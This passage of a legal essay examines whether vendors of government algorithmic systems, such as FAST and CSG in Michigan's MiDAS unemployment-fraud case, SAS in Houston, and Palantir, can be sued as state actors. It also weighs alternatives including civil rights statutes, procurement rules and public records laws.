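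*Warner* could help people who sue over advisory AI systems, since an official who cannot check a recommendation will predictably follow it. But the adviser in *Warner* was a government department, so its status as a state actor was not in question. A plaintiff suing the maker of an advisory system would still have to overcome *Tarkanian*, in which the Supreme Court held that a private association did not become a state actor by recommending a coach's suspension.

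Lawson thought FAST had a better argument than CSG. The agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before it began working with FAST, and FAST may have had little control over the policies it coded. But FAST had promised in its contract that its templates would meet legal requirements for delivering notices, and witnesses disagreed about whether its staff had helped to write them. He left these questions for a jury and rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith.

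### The ruling that FAST and CSG were state actors

When Lawson decided those motions, he overlooked the companies' argument that they were not state actors, so they asked him to reconsider. He did so in January 2022, this time with the evidence from discovery, and ruled against them again (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*, 2022).

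Lawson began from the rule that a company does not become a state actor just by working under public contracts, but the evidence in this case showed much closer ties than that. Both companies' staff had state email addresses. CSG's staff shared offices with agency staff and led teams that included state employees. FAST's staff worked beside agency employees and continually sought approval from agency managers. A state official, Clay Tierney, was the "dotted line supervisor" of both companies' employees. Lawson concluded that the agency was entwined with the companies' work on the system that had denied people due process.

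CSG had argued that the plaintiffs needed to prove a conspiracy. Lawson disagreed, reasoning that close cooperation on the disputed conduct can be enough to show joint action even without a conspiracy. This makes it easier to sue a vendor whose engineers made careless choices together with an agency but never intended to violate anyone's rights.

The ruling supports only the joint participation part of Crawford and Schultz's theory. Lawson noted that the Sixth Circuit limits the public function category to functions such as holding elections and taking private land for public use, and wrote that the category "plays no role here". He was not entirely consistent, because his first reason for treating each company as a state actor was a public function argument, that running unemployment benefits is traditionally a state power. But he did not hold that the companies met the public function test,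 and the rest of his reasoning concerns how they worked with the agency.

The evidence that made FAST and CSG state actors also shows that the agency knew too much about its system to excuse itself by saying it did not understand the product. It wrote the logic trees and supervised the people who coded them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his superiors ignored him. When the US Department of Labor warned in September 2015 that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud, the agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

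Under Lawson's reasoning, a vendor that kept its method secret and worked alone would have a stronger defence than FAST or CSG. SAS worked this way in Houston, where the school district could not check the scores. The accountability gap was much wider there than in Michigan, but a plaintiff would have found it harder to show joint participation.

### From 67,740 people to four plaintiffs

The plaintiffs had hoped to represent everyone whose fraud finding involved MiDAS. Lawson refused to certify a class in December 2020, although he saw "strong evidence" that the system's procedures failed basic due process requirements. Its faults had affected people differently. Some received confusing notices, some received none, and only some had their wages spread across the quarter. The number of decisions staff made also varied by case.

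He thought people found guilty only because they had not replied might have formed a class, but the plaintiffs in that group were poor representatives. Several had filed for bankruptcy without listing their claim against the companies as an asset, and the defendants would have spent much of the case attacking them for it.

The individual claims had weaknesses too. Cahoo said she had not known about the accusation, but someone had checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. Mendyk and Cole had admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies, though Mendyk testified that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. Lawson dismissed a fifth plaintiff, Hyon Pak, in 2021 because the evidence showed no constitutional injury.

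In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit ended the case against the last two agency supervisors in an opinion by Chief Judge Sutton (2023). According to Justia's summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the supervisors were entitled to judgment because the plaintiffs had not shown that the agency's procedures violated clearly established law. That left FAST and CSG as the only defendants. If Lawson had not treated them as state actors, the four remaining plaintiffs would have had no defendants left.

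The plaintiffs dropped the suit in January 2024, before trial, as Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. They settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would clearly have won, and FAST's side said the plaintiffs had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm. No jury decided whether FAST was responsible, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling that the companies were state actors. Other judges may find Lawson's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

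The state paid far more in a separate case. Grant Bauserman and others had sued the agency in state court under the Michigan constitution, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages. That October, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement over the seizure of people's property without due process. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, the same month Cahoo's case ended. About 3,200 people had joined the suit, and MiDAS cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

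Before legal fees, the companies' settlement came to $45,000 for each plaintiff, and the state's came to about $6,250 for each class member. But the state paid more than a hundred times as much in total, and the companies paid only about a third of one percent of what MiDAS cost. The state's settlement depended on a right to damages under Michigan's constitution, so claimants in a state without such a right could not have brought the same suit.

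## Reasons for vendor liability, objections and alternatives

After considering whether courts could treat vendors as state actors, Crawford and Schultz discuss in the last part of their essay whether courts should. They think the case for doing so is strongest when the state cannot repair the harm on its own, when no other law applies to the vendor, or when trade secrecy hides the evidence.

### When the agency cannot repair the system

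Arkansas officials knew little about how their home-care software worked or where it made mistakes, and no employee of the Houston school district could explain the teacher scores. Crawford and Schultz argue that in such cases an order against the agency doesn't reach the company best placed to fix the fault. They consider the objection that the agency can have the vendor fix the system or can hire another vendor, and they answer it with *West v. Atkins*, the prison doctor case. Personal liability gave doctors a reason to respect prisoners' rights, and Crawford and Schultz want vendors to have a similar incentive.

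A plaintiff who proved that a vendor was a state actor and had violated her rights could recover damages from the vendor, and usually her legal fees. A court could also issue an injunction against the vendor. Crawford and Schultz stress injunctions because, they say, a court cannot impose specific relief on a company outside its jurisdiction.

That is true of an order to rewrite software. But under the federal rules of procedure, an injunction against an agency also binds anyone who knows of the order and works with the agency to violate it, so a vendor could not help an agency keep using a forbidden formula. Making the vendor a defendant would let the court order it to correct the formula or recalculate old scores. The order would ordinarily go only as far as needed to remedy the plaintiffs' own injuries, so even as a defendant, SAS would probably have remained free to sell its product outside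 Houston.

Sometimes the government buyer can provide most of the remedy people need. Police in Chicago used ShotSpotter, a commercial system in which software detects apparent gunfire and a company analyst reviews the alert. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that a man named Williams spent nearly a year in jail after an alert led to his arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, and he sued the city. The city's inspector general had found that only 9.1 percent of police responses to alerts produced documented evidence of a gun offence, a finding the company disputes. In August 2025, the city settled a related class action by accepting that an alert alone does not justify stopping or frisking anyone, which it could do without changing the software.

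Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine an AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of who was at fault, then divide responsibility among developers, buyers and users. In the Chicago case, they treat the unreliable alerts from ShotSpotter's maker and the city's uncritical use of them as separate failures. This could help a plaintiff prove causation, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the company was a state actor to sue it under Section 1983.

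### Limits on damages

The threat of damages is weaker than the comparison with Atkins suggests. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable only if the plaintiff can trace the violation to the city's own policy or custom. Most federal appeals courts apply the same rule to private companies.

Crawford and Schultz cite *Shields v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2014) for the point that a company providing medical care to prisoners takes on part of the state's constitutional duty. The prisoner in that case had torn a tendon lifting weights, and a series of medical staff failed to get him surgery in time. But he lost because he could not show that a company policy caused the failure. The judges doubted that this requirement should protect companies, but they followed precedent.

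The rule may protect software vendors less, because a formula that a company applies to thousands of people looks very much like a policy. But if a coding error left out cerebral palsy, and nobody at the company chose the omission or knew about it, the company can say it had no such policy. It can also cite *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that mere carelessness does not violate the Due Process Clause. The plaintiff would have a better case if managers learned of the error and kept the system running.

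It is also unclear when private contractors can claim qualified immunity. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court voted five to four to deny it to guards at a privately run prison. Justice Breyer reasoned that competition and insurance already discourage private firms from being too timid or too aggressive. He limited the ruling to firms that take on a major administrative task for profit, with little direct government supervision. He also left open whether private defendants might have a separate good-faith defence.

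In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a private lawyer to claim immunity. A California city had hired him to help investigate a firefighter it suspected of faking an illness. He worked alongside city employees who could claim immunity themselves, and the Court did not want him to face the suit alone.

The defendants claiming immunity in both cases were individuals, and courts may treat companies differently. If courts do extend the reasoning to vendors, plaintiffs will have trouble choosing their evidence. Proof that a vendor's engineers shared an office with agency staff and took instructions from agency managers supports joint participation, but it also makes the engineers resemble the lawyer in *Filarsky*. Proof that the vendor worked with little supervision weakens both its claim to immunity and the case for joint participation. The companies in the Michigan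 case might also have escaped liability if they had had the defence that freed the last agency supervisors.

People harmed by a federal agency's vendor have an even harder time suing. Crawford and Schultz's survey of government AI includes Palantir, a data analytics company whose software helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people to deport. But Section 1983 concerns state authority, and in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue companies working for the federal government for damages over constitutional violations. John Malesko, a federal prisoner with a heart condition, had a heart attack after a guard at a privately run halfway house made him take the stairs. In discussing remedies, Crawford and Schultz cite the decision for its statement that injunctions are the proper way to stop organisations from acting unconstitutionally,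 but don't mention that Malesko lost.

In *The Blueprint for a Civil Rights Lawsuit against Government Surveillance Contractors* (2026), Blegen does not cite Crawford and Schultz but makes a similar argument about Palantir and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police. Because a damages suit over the companies' federal work would almost certainly fail, Blegen proposes suing over their state and local contracts and relies on *West*. The argument about joint participation is less convincing. Blegen suggests that Palantir may be entwined with government because it gives top jobs to former officials, but in *Brentwood*, the school athletics case, the people running the association were public officials at the time.

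Suing one company may also do little to change a system that has many suppliers. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, and Sam Adler, a student there, described ICE's technology in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*. ICE's contracts require products that can exchange data, so if one supplier withdraws, another can take its place. Liability for most suppliers might therefore not change what ICE does, though Palantir may be an exception because it joins the data together.

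Gillian Metzger, a constitutional scholar, had proposed a different approach in *Privatization as Delegation* (2003). Crawford and Schultz quote her statement that state action doctrine is the main tool courts use to keep private parties from wielding government power without constitutional limits. Metzger thought it a poor tool, because under its tests an agency can hand over a great deal of power and avoid constitutional limits by staying out of the details.

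Metzger would instead have courts ask whether the government has given a private party power over other people on its behalf. If so, the government would have to provide adequate ways to hold that party to constitutional limits, such as supervision or a right of appeal. This approach fits the Houston case well because the district's ignorance of the SAS formula, which makes joint participation hard to prove, would count against the arrangement. The district could respond by giving teachers a way to check their scores or by no longer using the scores. But the approach addresses how government delegates power, so it would be less useful to a plaintiff seeking damages from the vendor. Courts have continued to use the state action tests.

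### When no other law reaches the vendor

In 2019, almost no jurisdiction had strict rules for AI, and Crawford and Schultz feared that new rules might even protect its users. They cite a proposed federal housing rule that would have given defendants who used an industry-standard algorithm a complete defence to an initial case of discrimination. But they concede that the case for treating vendors as state actors would be weaker if regulators or injured people could pursue vendors under other laws.

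This is a policy reason, and Crawford and Schultz acknowledge that the Supreme Court has never made it an explicit part of the doctrine. Atkins was a state actor even though patients can ordinarily sue doctors for malpractice. A vendor therefore does not become a state actor because other laws leave a gap, and it would not automatically stop being one if a new law closed that gap.

Some plaintiffs have sued AI vendors under civil rights statutes, which do not require state action. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday says it only supplies software. As Mukherjee and Chang report, the judge ruled in July 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly be an agent of the employers, because they had delegated part of their hiring to its tools. In May 2025, she let the age discrimination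 claim proceed on behalf of a group of applicants. She did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminate, and the case was still under way in early 2026.

The judge reasoned, much as Crawford and Schultz do, that a company that performs part of a decision for someone else can share responsibility for it. But the applicants do not have to show that Workday meets any of the three state action tests.

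Renters in Massachusetts similarly used the Fair Housing Act against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords. They alleged that its scores harmed Black and Hispanic applicants by giving too much weight to credit history and too little to the income guaranteed by government housing vouchers. Under a settlement that the court approved in November 2024, SafeRent must withhold its score and recommendation for voucher holders in its "affordable" housing product for five years. The settlement also restricts SafeRent's other products unless the company meets certification requirements. These terms changed what SafeRent sells, whereas the Houston settlement restricted only one school district's use of a product.

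These statutes cover discrimination, but most of the disputes in the essay were about errors and unfair procedures. A vendor whose errors affected everyone equally could violate due process without breaking a discrimination law. The Arkansas software's treatment of cerebral palsy might fit disability law better, but a plaintiff would still have to prove discrimination as well as a mistake.

Another way to fill the gap is to control what agencies buy. Rubenstein (2021), in *Acquiring Ethical AI*, argues that federal purchasing rules can prevent harms that other laws don't address, and proposes reforms from planning a purchase to performing the contract. He had outlined the main steps in *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*. An agency would first assess the risks of the proposed system, including bias, secrecy and threats to privacy. It would then ask bidders about those risks and consider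 their answers when choosing a winner, so vendors would have to compete on safety as well as price.

In Houston, this would have raised the question of secrecy before any teacher received a score, and the district could have refused to buy a formula it could not test. A lawsuit comes only after someone has lost a job or benefits, and it may take years.

Federal policy has moved partly in this direction. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep people in charge of it and offer those affected a way to appeal. In a companion memorandum, it told agencies to write contracts that let them monitor AI systems and avoid dependence on a single vendor. These instructions do not bind states, cities or school districts, but some states have their own rules. A 2023 Connecticut law, for example, required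 the state's budget office to write policies for buying and using AI, including a requirement that agencies assess a system's likely impact before adopting it.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement scholar, doubts that buyers can regulate AI in this way. Orla Lynskey summarised his argument, which mainly concerns the UK, in a 2024 review for Jotwell. He argues that purchasing staff are badly placed to restrain the department that wants the system because they work for it. They also have most influence before the contract starts, but the department and the vendor can change how the system works afterwards. Where official guidance is vague, the vendor decides what a promise of "fairness" means in practice. He proposes an independent regulator with power to approve or block public sector AI.

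Actual purchases support some of these doubts. FAST promised Michigan that its letter templates would be lawful, but this did not help claimants, who had no warranty claim. Blegen notes that Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift, so it bypassed the usual purchasing process and city council members did not know about it. ICE's demand for compatible products shows a different limit. A government can write precise technical terms into its contracts when it wants to, but ICE used such terms to make surveillance easier. Purchasing rules work best when the agency wants to protect people and lacks only the knowledge or bargaining power to do so.

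### When trade secrecy hides the evidence

Crawford and Schultz's third reason is that a plaintiff can get more evidence from a vendor by suing it. In American civil cases, the parties must give each other relevant documents and answer questions under oath before trial, a process called discovery. Crawford and Schultz point out that technology companies routinely go through discovery, and that judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who may see them.

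Plaintiffs can get some access to a vendor's system without suing the vendor. In the Houston case, SAS was not a defendant but eventually let the teachers' expert examine its system. Federal rules also let a plaintiff subpoena documents from people and companies outside the lawsuit. Suing the vendor would still give her more leverage. If a defendant defies an order to produce evidence, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved against it, which is a serious threat to a company determined to keep its formula secret.

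But the vendor may not be able to explain the system either. Calo and Citron (2020) report in *The Automated Administrative State* that the Arkansas algorithm's creators and software vendors were as unable or unwilling as the agency to explain how it worked. The system had reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed errors the plaintiffs found and often lacked the expertise to find them. Discovery would still have exposed the code and test records, but the plaintiffs would have had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

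Calo and Citron argue that this ignorance removes much of the justification for an agency's power. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and respond flexibly to individual cases, and an agency that relies on a system it does not understand gives up both. They therefore want agencies to adopt technology only when it strengthens these qualities. On this view, making the vendor pay would leave the main problem in place, because the agency would still be using a system it could not understand.

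Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, also objects to secrecy but would rely on public records laws. Crawford and Schultz cite a draft of her article, and she cites them only as one of the few sources to discuss the Medicaid cases. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws, anyone can request government records, including journalists and people the system has not harmed. This takes some of the burden off benefit claimants, who rarely have the money for a long lawsuit.

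Bloch-Wehba criticises the protective orders that Crawford and Schultz accept as part of discovery. Such an order lets one plaintiff's lawyers see a formula on condition that they tell nobody else, so the next claimant has to start again. The breathalyser maker Dräger discloses its source code to criminal defendants on these terms. When two defence experts presented flaws in the code to a convention of drink-driving lawyers, the company accused them of defamation and of breaking the order. The Idaho Medicaid plaintiffs turned down a protective order because they wanted everyone in the programme to have the information.

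Records laws also have gaps. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency controls, which courts judge partly by whether the agency has used or relied on them. Bloch-Wehba argues that a formula behind government decisions should count as an agency record regardless of the contract's terms, but few courts have considered the question.

The act also exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. Courts used to generally require proof that disclosure would do substantial harm, for example to the company's competitive position. In June 2019, the Supreme Court dropped the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, holding that the exemption covers commercial information that its owner customarily keeps private and that the government has promised to keep secret. A vendor can now strengthen its claim to secrecy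 by getting that promise written into the contract. The AI Now Institute had filed a brief on the losing side of the case.

State laws sometimes give the public more access. Connecticut forbids agencies to sign contracts that impair the public's right to see records, and an Illinois court ordered a county to release details of the computer model it used to value property for tax. But an agency cannot release records it does not have. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman studied six predictive algorithms that local governments used and found that the governments often had few records about them, because either nobody had created the records or the contractors had kept them. A records request to the Houston district, for example, would not have produced the SAS formula.

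In such a case, either the plaintiff needs discovery from the vendor or the agency has to secure access before it buys. A 2019 Washington State bill that the legislature did not pass would have required automated decision systems to be open to inspection by state agencies and independent auditors, and banned nondisclosure terms in the contracts.
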